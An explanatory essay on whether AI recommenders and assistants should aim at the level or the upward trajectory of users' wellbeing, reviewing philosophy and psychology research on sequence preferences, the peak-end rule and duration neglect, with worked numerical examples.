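# Should AI Systems Target the Trajectory of a Person's Wellbeing or Its Level?

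## What does it mean to target a trajectory of wellbeing rather than a level?

The designers of an AI system could judge its success by how well off its users are (the level of their wellbeing) or by whether they are becoming better off (the trajectory). These measures can favour different behaviour by the system, because a person can be doing well without improving, or improving a great deal while still doing badly.

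The question arises for two kinds of software, recommenders and AI assistants. A recommender uses a record of a person's interests and behaviour to pick items to show them, such as videos, posts or products. Some recommenders are already built to support wellbeing. *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being* (2026), a survey, describes systems, mainly for elderly people, that use sensors and a user's current state to suggest activities and encourage social contact. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, converses in ordinary language. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations.

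An objective is the goal that designers set for an AI system, usually a quantity to maximise. During training, the system receives a number, called the reward, for what it does, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more common. For assistants, the reward is mostly based on the judgments of human raters, who compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, in *Position*). This procedure doesn't measure wellbeing, so a designer who wants to include wellbeing in the reward has to supply a number for it and decide whether that number represents a level or a change.

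### Three example profiles

Philosophers mostly use "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is only useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists identify wellbeing with pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theorists with getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists with a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. The choice between level and change arises under all three, so we can treat wellbeing as a number for now.

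Momentary wellbeing is how well off a person is at one time. We write its value in period t as w_t, so w_3 is a person's wellbeing on day three. Plotting these values against time gives the person's profile. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble notes that such graphs are common among philosophers and describes the simplest way to read one. This is additivism, the view that the wellbeing in a whole life equals the sum of the wellbeing in its moments, or the area under the curve. Bramble rejects the graph altogether, arguing that only whole lives can go well or badly for someone. On that view, a designer could still record how people feel from hour to hour, but the record would not show how well off they were at each hour. Most of the literature assumes that people can be well or badly off at particular times.

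A level target adds up or averages momentary wellbeing and ignores the order of the moments. A change target rewards a rise in wellbeing, from a baseline or from one period to the next. Three invented five-day profiles, scored from 0 to 10, show how much the two targets can differ.

| Profile | Daily wellbeing | Total | Last day minus first | Slope per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
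| Rising | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 | +4 | +1 |
| Falling | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 20 | −4 | −1 |

A level target ranks the steady profile first and ties the other two, because they contain the same five numbers in opposite order. A target of last day minus first day (w_5 − w_1) ranks the rising profile first, the steady one second and the falling one last. But the person with the rising profile is worse off than the person with the steady one on every day, including the last.

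Both rankings hold even if the step from 2 to 3 on the scale matters more than the step from 6 to 7. As long as a higher number means a better day, the steady profile is still better, day by day, than the rising one, the rising and falling profiles still contain the same days, and only the rising profile ends higher than it began.

The slope in the last column is the average rate at which a profile rises or falls, taken from the straight line that fits it best. Over five days, the slope depends on every day except the middle one, while last-minus-first uses only the first and last days. The two measures rank these simple examples in the same order, but they may not do so with real data, which are noisier.

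Every change target also needs a baseline to measure the change against, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a result counts as a success or a failure. Suppose the rising profile belongs to someone recovering from flu with an assistant's advice, and that without the advice their wellbeing would have gone 2, 4, 6, 7, 7. On day five, their wellbeing is up by 4 from the first day and by 1 from the day before. But it is 1 point lower than it would have been without the advice, and the total over the five days is 6 points lower (20 against 26). Counterfactual gain is a person's wellbeing with the system minus what it would have been without it. Here it is negative, even though the person improved every day. Designers can't observe what would have happened without the system, so to use this baseline they have to estimate it, for instance from similar people who did not use the system.

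### Two senses of "trajectory"

Much recent writing on AI and wellbeing calls for attention to trajectories, and most of it uses the word to mean measuring over a long period. Anderson and colleagues recommend that developers "evaluate trajectories rather than isolated turns", by which they mean looking at effects that appear days or weeks after a conversation, such as less regret, better self-control or better relationships. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises training on immediate satisfaction. One of its examples is a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Gabriel and colleagues observe that recommenders also tend to optimise for short-term reward rather than the cumulative long-term value of their recommendations.

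One can accept all of this without valuing improvement for its own sake. The worry is that the cancer specialists may become worse at their work, and an objective that included the quality of their work over a long enough period would reflect that loss without a separate term for decline.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) gave the clearest statement of a level target with an unlimited horizon in *Back to Bentham?*. They asked how to value an extended experience, such as a medical procedure, or a Kenyan safari together with the slide shows afterwards. They started from instant utility, the pleasure or displeasure of a moment, and set rules for combining moments into a total. Making any moment better must never lower the total. If one stretch of experience is better than another, it must stay better whatever comes before or after it. Adding a stretch that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant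 must not change the total. From these rules they proved that the total is a sum over time of the value of each moment, so only the time spent at each level matters, not the order of the moments. The proof applies equally to forty minutes and forty years.

People who value the upward direction itself have to reject at least one of those rules. The last-minus-first target breaks the rule about better moments. If day one of the rising profile goes up from 2 to 6 and the other days stay the same, the score drops from 4 to 0.

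Over a longer horizon, a level target can also rank the rising profile above the falling one, but only because it counts more of the later days. If both profiles stay for another five days at the level they had reached, 6 for the rising one and 2 for the falling one, their ten-day totals are 50 and 30. A level target that had tied them now ranks the rising profile higher, though the steady profile still ranks first with 70. A change target can also have a very short horizon. An assistant that asked users for their mood at the start and end of a ten-minute chat, and received the difference as its reward, would be targeting a direction over ten minutes.

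Economists often discount later benefits, counting them for less than earlier ones. If each day counts for a tenth less than the day before, the falling profile scores about 17.2 and the rising one about 15.5. Order then matters, but only because of impatience, and decline scores better than improvement. A pure level target weights all times equally. Kahneman and colleagues argued for this, partly because discounting favours acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits.

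AI companies' statements mix the two senses. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant to behave, asks Claude to give weight to users' "long-term flourishing", which concerns the horizon. It also expresses the hope that people will "leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off", which concerns change but leaves open whether the baseline is how they felt when they arrived or how they would have felt if they had spent the time some other way. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI likewise promises to help users "make progress" and to measure usefulness over the long term as well as whether a user liked an answer in the moment. Neither document needs to settle the matter, because neither is a formula for a reward, but someone who writes such a formula does.

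### Why direction might matter

People who care about direction may do so for three reasons, and each calls for something different from a designer.

Improvement may be good in itself. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman compares a life that rises from deprivation to contentment with one that falls from early bliss to misery, where both contain the same total of momentary wellbeing. Velleman thinks most people would call the rising life better, a preference "between trends, as opposed to sums". Philosophers call the idea that the trend itself matters the shape-of-a-life hypothesis. If it is true, and holds for periods as short as a few days, the rising profile is better than the falling one even when the numbers already include every feeling, and a level target misses that difference.

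Improvement may also cause good feelings. People enjoy getting fitter or watching a debt shrink, and a decline can be frightening while things are still tolerable. But these feelings happen at particular moments, so an accurate record of those moments already includes them. Kahneman and colleagues insisted on this point, noting that how much someone enjoys a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer, and that the afternoon's score should reflect the difference. A designer who favors a trajectory target only because improvement feels good should instead measure feelings well and keep the level target, because a bonus for improvement would count the same pleasure twice.

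The direction of someone's wellbeing may also help predict its future level. Someone whose wellbeing has climbed for five days may be more likely to have a good sixth day than someone whose wellbeing has dropped for five. If so, a level target with a longer horizon or a decent forecast already accounts for direction. In general, there is good evidence that wellbeing data help with forecasting. The OECD (2025), in guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing, cites studies that link people's current life satisfaction, positive feelings and sense of purpose to their later physical and mental health, education and work. However, those findings are mostly about levels, and they do not establish that a recent rise adds information. Short-run direction can also mislead. An athlete's comfort falls during an intensely uncomfortable gym session, but Anderson and colleagues mention that the session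 may still add to long-term wellbeing.

One way to tell the reasons apart is to imagine that no days follow day five, and that the daily scores already include the pleasure of hope and the distress of dread. There is then no future for the trend to predict, and the total already counts the feelings it causes. Anyone who still prefers the rising profile to the falling one must think that the direction is good in itself.

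### What the numbers measure

So far we have not explained how to measure w_t. In practice wellbeing is not directly observable, as Gabriel and colleagues stress, so researchers measure proxies that they expect to track it. Three kinds of self-report matter most here.

In momentary reports, people say how they feel now. In experience sampling, for example, a device prompts people at intervals through the day to record what they are experiencing. Such reports come closest to a profile because they produce one number per moment. The OECD calls these feelings "affect" and advises asking about them over a short period, such as the past 24 hours, for which answers are most accurate.

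Life satisfaction measures record a person's considered judgment of their life as a whole, or of some part of it. Governments prefer them to measures of momentary happiness. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected life satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys. Frijters, in *Happiness fast and slow* (2024), knew of no official policy evaluation that used a clear measure of momentary happiness.

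A remembered evaluation is a single overall judgment of an experience after it has ended, such as a patient's judgment of a procedure or a user's judgment of a conversation.

These measures can give different results for the same days. Momentary reports add up to 20 for both the rising and falling profiles. Remembered evaluations would probably differ, since psychologists have found that such judgments depend heavily on the most intense moment and the last one, and the rising profile ends at 6 while the falling one ends at 2. A designer who targets the highest possible rating afterwards, which looks like a level target, could therefore get a system that favours good endings. Life satisfaction is harder to predict. A person who reflects on life as a whole may well take into account that things are improving, in which case their level of life satisfaction already partly reflects the direction.

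The OECD also recommends asking about eudaimonia, the component of subjective wellbeing that involves feeling that one is living well. Eudaimonia includes a sense of personal growth, so even a question about the present can be partly about change.

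## Do people prefer experiences that improve over time?

Economists' standard model of choice over time discounts later benefits, so it favours the falling profile over the rising one. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out that the model assumes a single discount rate can represent all the different motives people have when they choose between sooner and later. With a positive rate, the best order for a fixed set of events is from best to worst. When several researchers offered people such choices in the early 1990s, most people preferred to go from worst to best.

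### Choosing between ready-made sequences

Loewenstein and Sicherman surveyed people about pay in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* (1991). According to Frederick and Loewenstein's *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (2008), 83% of the respondents preferred a five-year salary that rose gradually from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The falling salary is worth more financially, because someone who saved part of the early pay could spend as much each year as the rising salary allows and keep the interest. Loewenstein and Prelec's *Negative Time Preference* (1991) reports that explaining this to respondents did little to change their minds.

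Dinners, unlike wages, can't be saved for later. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between a free meal at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant, and 86% chose the French. Of those, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when the offer was both dinners, one in each month, 57% put the French dinner second. No discount rate fits both answers, because the first implies that the earlier month counts for more and the second that the later month does. The same shift occurred when a dinner at home replaced the Greek meal. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so mentioning the dinner at home hardly changed what was on offer and only reminded the students that they were choosing between two sequences.

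The preference for improvement also depends on how close together the events are. Forty-eight visitors to a Chicago science museum imagined two weekend trips to a city where they had once lived, one to see former colleagues they liked a lot and one to see an irritating aunt who cooked horribly. When the trips fell on this weekend and the next, 90% chose to see the aunt first. When 26 weeks separated the trips, only 52% did. When both trips were about half a year away but a week apart, 83% did. Loewenstein and Prelec concluded that people want improvement within a set of events that seem to belong together, but are impatient for the better event when the events are too far apart to form a set. Frederick and Loewenstein later noted that the respondents may simply have wanted to get the visit to the aunt over with, and might have felt the same if it had been the only trip.

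A deadline alone can make people think in sequences. Another 101 museum visitors said when they would use two coupons for expensive dinners. Those given no time limit planned the first dinner for a median of 2 weeks ahead and the second for 8, while those given a two-year limit planned them for 4 and 26 weeks ahead. A limit only removes options, so it should not make anyone wait longer. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that the two-year limit gave people a longer stretch of time to fill.

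The speed of improvement seems to matter as well. Loewenstein and Prelec describe an experiment by Hsee and Abelson (1991) in which participants played a game where the chance of winning rose or fell at one of three rates. Players whose chances rose found the game more satisfying than players whose chances fell, and the difference was larger when the change was faster. If this holds for wellbeing, a gain of three points in a day feels better than the same gain over a month. A target defined as wellbeing on the last day minus wellbeing on the first would score the two gains equally, while a target based on slope would favour the faster one.

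### A formula for sequences

Loewenstein and Prelec built a formula from two motives, a liking for improvement and a wish to spread good things out. The evidence for the second came from 37 Yale undergraduates, who chose whether to have a French dinner on the first or second of three weekends. When they would be eating at home on the third weekend, 84% chose the second. When a lobster dinner was already set for the third weekend, only 46% did. The third weekend was the same under both options, so it should not have affected the choice if people simply add up the value of each weekend. The students broke one of the rules behind the level target of Kahneman and colleagues, that the better of two periods stays better whatever comes after it.

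Written with momentary wellbeing as the value of each period, the formula is:

Value = Σ w_t + β Σ d_t + σ Σ |d_t|

The first term is the ordinary total. The other two compare the profile with one that has the same total spread evenly over the same days. For each day t, d_t is the even profile's running total minus the person's actual running total. It is positive when the person is behind the even profile and so has better days to come. The sum of these gaps is the improvement score, and β is the weight the person puts on it, positive for people who like improvement and negative for people who like decline. The last term adds up the absolute values of the gaps, so it measures unevenness, and its weight, σ, is negative for people who like things spread evenly.

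The rising profile (2, 3, 4, 5, 6) and the falling one (6, 5, 4, 3, 2) both total 20, so the even profile to compare them with is 4 every day.

| Running totals | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (4 each day) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | |
| Rising | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 20 | |
| Gap, d_t | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Falling | 6 | 11 | 15 | 18 | 20 | |
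| Gap, d_t | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −10 |

The rising profile is therefore worth 20 + 10β + 10σ and the falling one 20 − 10β + 10σ. They are equally uneven, so the σ term is the same for both, and anyone with a positive β prefers the rising one. The steady profile of 7s has no gaps and is worth 35. The rising profile is worth more than that only if β + σ is greater than 1.5.

For a five-day profile, the improvement score is exactly ten times the slope, so β sets how much weight the slope gets. Ignoring unevenness, the formula is equivalent to a weighted total in which day one has a weight of 1 − 2β, day three has a weight of 1 and day five has a weight of 1 + 2β. A preference for improvement is therefore the reverse of discounting, since it gives later days more weight. If β is above 0.5, the first day has a negative weight and a better first day lowers the score, as it did with the last-minus-first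 target.

Loewenstein and Prelec derived the improvement score from the pleasures of anticipation and memory. A treat on day four of five gives three days of looking forward and one day of looking back. For the rising profile, multiplying each day's wellbeing by the number of days before it and adding the results gives 50 for anticipation. Using the number of days after it instead gives 30 for recollection. The improvement score is half the difference, or 10. On this reading, β mostly represents the enjoyment of looking forward.

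To test the formula, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 52 museum visitors to rate 30 orderings of the same five weekends: one very enjoyable, two moderately enjoyable and two boring. They fitted the formula to each person separately and found a positive β for 77% and a negative σ for 67%. The predicted ratings had an average correlation of 0.52 with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.38 for a discounting model that allowed later weekends to have more weight than earlier ones, and 0.08 for one that assumed impatience.

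People who rated whole sequences of weekends disliked decline and wanted a good finish, but many would rather not sit through two dull weekends in a row to get it. The lowest-rated ordering, with an average of 3.3 out of 10, declined steadily from the very enjoyable weekend to the two boring ones. The steady climb came only fifth, at 6.1. The favourite, at 7.3, alternated moderate and boring weekends and finished with the very enjoyable one. In a second study, which used 18 of the orderings but not this favourite, the steady climb tied for first place.

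Every ordering in the first study contained the same five weekends, so the ratings can't show how much total enjoyment anyone would give up for improvement. The average fitted values, 0.28 for β and −0.13 for σ, are in points on a rating scale that each person anchored with their own best and worst orderings. They imply that a typical respondent would rate the rising profile above an even run of 4s and the falling one below it, but they don't show whether anyone would choose the rising profile over the steady 7s. Some people will accept a worse total for a better direction, at least over short periods. Loewenstein and Prelec cite work by Varey and Kahneman in which people strongly preferred brief episodes of decreasing discomfort, even when the total discomfort was greater.

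### Building and pricing a sequence

In nearly all of these studies, people chose between or rated complete sequences whose trends were easy to see. Frederick and Loewenstein suspected that this way of asking caused much of the preference for improvement, so they tried two other ways.

First, a hundred Pittsburgh residents waiting for possible jury duty chose how to spread 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Averaged over the three kinds of event, 47% of the sequences were roughly flat, 27% declined and 26% improved. Ninety MIT undergraduates spread 20 headaches, massages and sushi dinners over five years, with similar results: 50% roughly flat, 25% declining and 25% improving.

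The MIT students were more likely to choose improvement for bad events than for good ones, which the averages don't show. For headaches, 56% chose improvement, which meant having most of them early. Only 12% did so for massages and 8% for sushi, where improvement meant saving the treats for later. Dread of pain seems to be a stronger motive than the pleasure of waiting for something nice. How a person arranged the headaches also barely predicted how they arranged the massages (the correlations were 0.03 and 0.05), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person has a general taste for improvement.

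The preference for improvement disappeared when people were asked to name a price. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 181 Princeton undergraduates to compare two offers for taking part in a study. One laboratory would pay $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year. The other would pay $1,000 now and an unstated sum in a year, and the students named the sum that would make the offers equally good. Anyone who valued improvement for its own sake could have named less than $2,000, but only four students did, and the average answer was $2,711.

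People could give opposite answers about the same events depending on whether they chose between options or set a price on them. Offered dinners at a French and a Greek restaurant a month apart, 51% of one group preferred to have the better meal, the French one, last, but only 37% of another group would pay more for that order. Another study used three events on successive days: an electric shock followed by a blood test, holding a hand in ice water, and a dull counting task. When students chose the order, 73% wanted the worst first, but students who named the payment they would need asked for about the same amount whatever the order. The clearest reversal involved eating three ounces of ketchup for money. Of the people who chose a date, 81% wanted to eat it that day rather than the next day or three months later. Of those who set a price for each date, only 14% asked for less to eat it that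 day than later.

Frederick and Loewenstein think that asking people for a price makes them think like investors, who want income early and debts late. Prices may therefore be a poor guide to wellbeing, but choices may be too. People who look at charts of rising and falling salaries may notice little more than the direction of each, and choose a rising one because improvement sounds better than deterioration.

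Later work on money found similar results. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* (Scholten, Read and Sanborn, 2016) reviews two studies that used real payments and did not describe the money as wages or anything else. Participants compared sequences such as $32 then $16, $24 twice, and $16 then $32. In one study, 80% preferred the falling sequence to the rising one, and 93% preferred the constant sequence to the rising one. In the other, the figures were 62% and 82%. Scholten and colleagues explain such choices with a model in which people weigh the total against the time it takes to build up.

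It is unclear why the wage survey's results differed so much. Loewenstein and Sicherman showed museum visitors column charts of large sums described as wages or rent, while the later researchers showed students tables of small, unlabelled sums. Scholten and colleagues note that people like rising sequences more when the sums are large and when the money comes from work, perhaps because they expect pay to go up. Money can also benefit someone later than it arrives, so a person can prefer early payment and still want their life to improve.

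Newer studies have found some preference for improvement, but not a general one. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, had 101 students rate ways of distributing deaths, or lives saved, over three years. In every version of the question, between 55% and 62% rated an even spread best, such as saving 8 people each year rather than all 24 in the first or the last year. When the researchers fitted Loewenstein and Prelec's formula to each student, only 29 of the 101 had a positive β. But the museum visitors were rating their own weekends, and students thinking about strangers' lives may care more about treating each year's victims equally.

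*Preference-based serial decisions are counterintuitively influenced by emotion regulation and conscientiousness* (2019) compares how the same people made a series of choices and how they rated sequences of experiences. In each task, most people favoured ascending order and a distinct minority favoured descending order, but the minority was not made up of the same people in both. Someone who took their favourite first when choosing might give the highest ratings to sequences that kept it for last.

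### Nine motives

If a person's answers change this much with the task, looking for a single underlying preference may be a mistake. Frederick and Loewenstein list nine motives, three for each shape of sequence, and argue that each way of asking brings only some of them to mind. When designing a wellbeing objective, it matters whether a motive concerns how well off the person is during the sequence or something else.

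| Motive | Shape it favours | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation and dread | Improving | Feelings during the sequence |
| Contrast with what came before | Improving | Feelings during the sequence |
| Extrapolation | Improving | Imagined events after the sequence ends |
| Uncertainty | Declining | The risk that later outcomes never arrive |
| Opportunity cost | Declining | What early gains could earn |
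| Pure time preference | Declining | Caring less about later wellbeing |
| Diminishing marginal utility | Flat | How much each extra event adds on top of others |
| Equity among selves | Flat | Fairness between the person now and later |
| Dividing equally | Flat | A rule of thumb |

Two of the three motives for preferring improvement concern wellbeing. One is anticipation, since people enjoy waiting for a good weekend but not for a root canal. The other is contrast with the past. A decent day may feel better after a bad one, and someone who adapts to each new level will experience a rising sequence as a series of gains. Accurate daily scores already include the feelings involved in both.

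There is also some doubt about whether contrast affects how people feel. Frederick and Loewenstein cite an experiment by Novemsky and Ratner (2003) in which people who ate two jellybeans expected the first to affect their enjoyment of the second, but it did not. In another study, people enjoyed an average song no more when it followed a song they liked less than when it followed one they liked better. These are small pleasures, and recovery from illness may well be different. But if people choose improving sequences because they wrongly expect contrast to make them happier, giving them such sequences won't deliver the benefit they expected.

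The third motive for preferring improvement is extrapolation. People who see the sequence 2, 3, 4 tend to expect it to continue to 5 and beyond, and tend to expect 4, 3, 2 to keep falling, so they no longer treat the two as having equal totals. Frederick and Loewenstein warn that people may extrapolate even when an experimenter has told them not to. For instance, they may refuse to believe that health which has declined for a year will return to normal the next day. This makes it harder to test the value of direction by imagining that no days follow day five, because a person can accept that condition and still be influenced by the days they would normally expect.

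The idea that improvement is good in itself is not among the nine. People may still believe it, and philosophers have defended it, but savouring, dread, expected contrast and extrapolation could produce all the choices in these experiments without it.

### What a designer can infer

Suppose the maker of a wellbeing app wants to set β from users' own preferences. If the app shows users two graphs of the coming month with equal totals and asks which they want, most will probably pick the one that goes up. If it asks them to distribute ten pleasant outings over the month, the most common answer will probably be to spread them evenly. Neither answer measures how much users value improvement. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that a true preference should reflect how a person ranks competing goals, not only which goals the question brought to mind. The app could get closer to users' true preferences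 by asking in several ways, showing them where their answers conflict, and letting them decide what to do about it.

Learning preferences from behaviour has a similar problem. A recommender's data mostly consist of single choices, and in the French dinner experiment people were more impatient when choosing about a single event. Someone who watches the best video first every evening might put it last when planning the whole evening. Loewenstein and Prelec argued in 1991 that any habit or custom that breaks activity into isolated choices encourages impatience. A system trained on individual clicks could therefore learn that its users prefer declining sequences, when their choices are partly a result of how it presents the options.

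The evidence on unpleasant events is firmer. People chose to get the visit to the aunt, the shock and the ketchup over with, and in the allocation studies they moved headaches forward much more readily than they put treats off. An assistant helping someone plan a week that includes a dreaded phone call therefore has good reason to suggest making the call early. Targeting the level of wellbeing would lead to the same suggestion if the days of dread are counted, so the assistant doesn't need to give extra weight to improvement.

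When two plans have equal totals, a designer could use the preference for improvement to break the tie, provided the user will see the plan as a whole. But 12 of the 52 museum visitors who rated weekends did not have a positive β, so it would be better to let users set the order themselves. The experiments give much less support to a target that would trade a higher total for steeper improvement, because most of them didn't offer people that trade. Hsee (1999), as described by Frederick and Loewenstein, came close with two series of four dinners. The ascending series cost $20, $27, $38 and $50, and the descending series was worth $10 more in total. Although 68% of respondents predicted that the ascending series would be the better experience, 51% chose the descending one.

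## Do people remember an experience by its peak, its end or its trend?

People who choose between sequences in advance often pick the one that improves. But users usually rate a conversation, or a month with an app, after it is over. In most experiments, people judging a past experience give most weight to its most intense moment and its last one (the peak-end rule), and its length makes little difference (duration neglect).

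A steady rise scores well under the peak-end rule because its best moment is also its last, but a profile can score equally well without rising. Suppose a person rates a past period by averaging its best day and its last day. The rising profile (2, 3, 4, 5, 6) then scores 6 and the falling one (6, 5, 4, 3, 2) scores 4. The profile (6, 2, 2, 2, 6) also scores 6, although its slope is zero and its total is 18, compared with 20 for the rising profile. Someone who remembered experiences by their trend would rate the rising profile above this one.

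### Cold water

Varey and Kahneman (1992) showed people lists of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. People judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, which adds five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has the higher total (19 versus 15), but the shorter one has the higher average of its worst and last ratings (8 versus 6). Across all the lists, the worst and last ratings together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and adding duration raised this by only 3 percentage points.

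These people were judging someone else's discomfort. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people would judge their own pain the same way and then act on that judgment. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature gradually rose to 15°C. Some students did the short trial first and others did the long one first. Nobody told them that the trials would differ.

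The students used a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was about 8.4 in both trials. During the extra 30 seconds of the long trial it fell by 2.65, so the end still hurt, but less. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one, even though the short one would have caused less pain overall. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

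The preference for the long trial came from students who felt some relief at the end. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief and split 6 to 5 in favour of the short one. Students' choices correlated strongly with which trial they thought was more uncomfortable overall (0.80) and only weakly with which they thought had lasted longer (0.16).

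The experiment can't separate the effect of the ending from that of the trend, because the last 30 seconds of the long trial were both milder and improving. It does show that people neglect duration when they choose which experience to repeat, as well as when they rate experiences on a scale.

### Colonoscopies

In Redelmeier and Kahneman's *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), patients reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and judged the total pain afterwards. Their judgments reflected how much pain they had felt at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. The procedures took between 4 and 69 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad. Kahneman and colleagues add that the doctors and nurses, who could not see the patients' ratings, showed the same pattern when they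 estimated each patient's overall discomfort.

These were only correlations, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, changed the ending in a randomised trial with 682 outpatients. Once the instrument was in as far as it would go, the staff opened a sealed envelope to learn whether to give the usual procedure or a modified one. In the modified version, they left the tip resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which is uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the procedure. The patients did not know which version they had.

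| | Usual ending | Milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Had another colonoscopy later | 48% | 53% |

The milder ending improved patients' memories, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The trial mainly tested whether more patients would return for another colonoscopy, and the difference of five percentage points could easily have arisen by chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' history, their reasons for the procedure and its findings.

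This trial shows that patients remember a procedure as less unpleasant when its last minutes are gentler. People often cite it as proof that patients remember more pain as less, but the two groups suffered about equally. The modified procedure took less than a minute longer on average, and multiplying average pain by average duration gives a total of about 97 for the milder ending and 99 for the usual one. The cold-water experiment is better evidence that people will choose more pain over less.

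Remembered discomfort also correlated most strongly with average pain (0.56), ahead of the worst pain (0.44). Its correlation with pain in the last three minutes (0.33) was about the same as with pain in the first three (0.32), and its correlation with duration was only 0.10.

### Whole lives

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people in three studies to rate how desirable a whole life was. People rated a wonderful life as better if it ended abruptly than if it continued for some mildly pleasant years. Diener and colleagues named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as better if it had some extra, moderately bad years at the end. This is the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, named after the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

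According to Margin Notes' *Life as a Story*, a summary of Kahneman's later account of the research, people rated the happy life of one character, Jen, as no more desirable when it lasted 60 years than when it lasted 30. Adding five years that were only slightly happy lowered the rating.

Judging a life by its average year would explain all these answers, since mildly pleasant years lower the average of a wonderful life and moderately bad years raise the average of a terrible one. It would not explain why Diener and colleagues found that extra years had a weaker effect in the middle of a life than at the end. The ending therefore counts for more than its share of the average. As with the cold water, a preference for improvement could also explain the answers, because the wonderful life gets worse towards its end and the terrible one gets better.

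The raters were also judging short descriptions of other people's lives, so the results may have little to do with memory. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* extends the finding by showing that events after a person's death can change how others rate the life. Such events can't change how the person felt while alive, so these ratings must partly reflect something else, such as what the life achieved. Philosophers who give special weight to the end of a life often have achievement in mind too.

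### Comparing peak, end and trend

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The correlation between the peak and end of an experience and people's later evaluations of it was 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661). This is large for psychology and means that the peak and end account for about a third of the variation in evaluations. The average of the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well. The trend, the first moment and the least intense moment predicted them less well, and duration had almost no effect.

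A designer who wants users to look back fondly on an experience therefore has more reason to provide a good peak and a good ending than a steady rise. In a five-day course, one excellent session and a strong finish will probably do more than making each session slightly better than the one before. A system trained on ratings given afterwards could learn to favour peaks and endings too. Kahneman and colleagues accept that trend may still have some influence, citing Hsee and Abelson's experiments on the speed of change.

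However, a correlation of 0.581 doesn't show that people ignore the rest of an experience. A person's best day and last day are usually better in a good month than in a bad one, so the peak and end predict evaluations partly because they reflect the average. To find out whether people give these moments extra weight, researchers have to check whether adding the peak and end improves a prediction that already includes the average.

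### Days and months

Outside the laboratory, knowing the peak and end of an experience only slightly improves predictions of how people will rate it. Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, asked 810 people in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark to divide the previous day into episodes and report how they had felt in each. Their average feeling, weighted by episode length, best predicted how they rated the day as a whole. How the day ended made no difference to the rating, but having had an awful moment did affect it, and having had a wonderful one sometimes did.

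*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch et al., 2025) reports a longer test with 1,889 people in Germany and Poland, most of them women. Several times a day for four weeks, participants rated how happy they felt, which produced 131,575 reports. At the end, they answered one or two of three questions about their happiness. The researchers predicted these answers from each person's average report, then added their happiest and last reports.

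| Question after four weeks | Variation explained by the average | With happiest and last reports added |
|---|---|---|
| "In general, I feel happy" | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| What was your average response over the four weeks? | 54.9% | 55.1% |

The happiest and last reports both affected answers to the general question, but even there they explained only another 2.4% of the variation. Only the last report had a detectable effect on answers about the past four weeks, and neither had one on answers about the average response. Using each person's best week and last week instead improved the predictions for all three questions. But a week is a quarter of the whole period, so a person's best week correlates strongly with their average (0.89), and Scharbert and colleagues warn that the stronger effects may be partly a statistical artefact.

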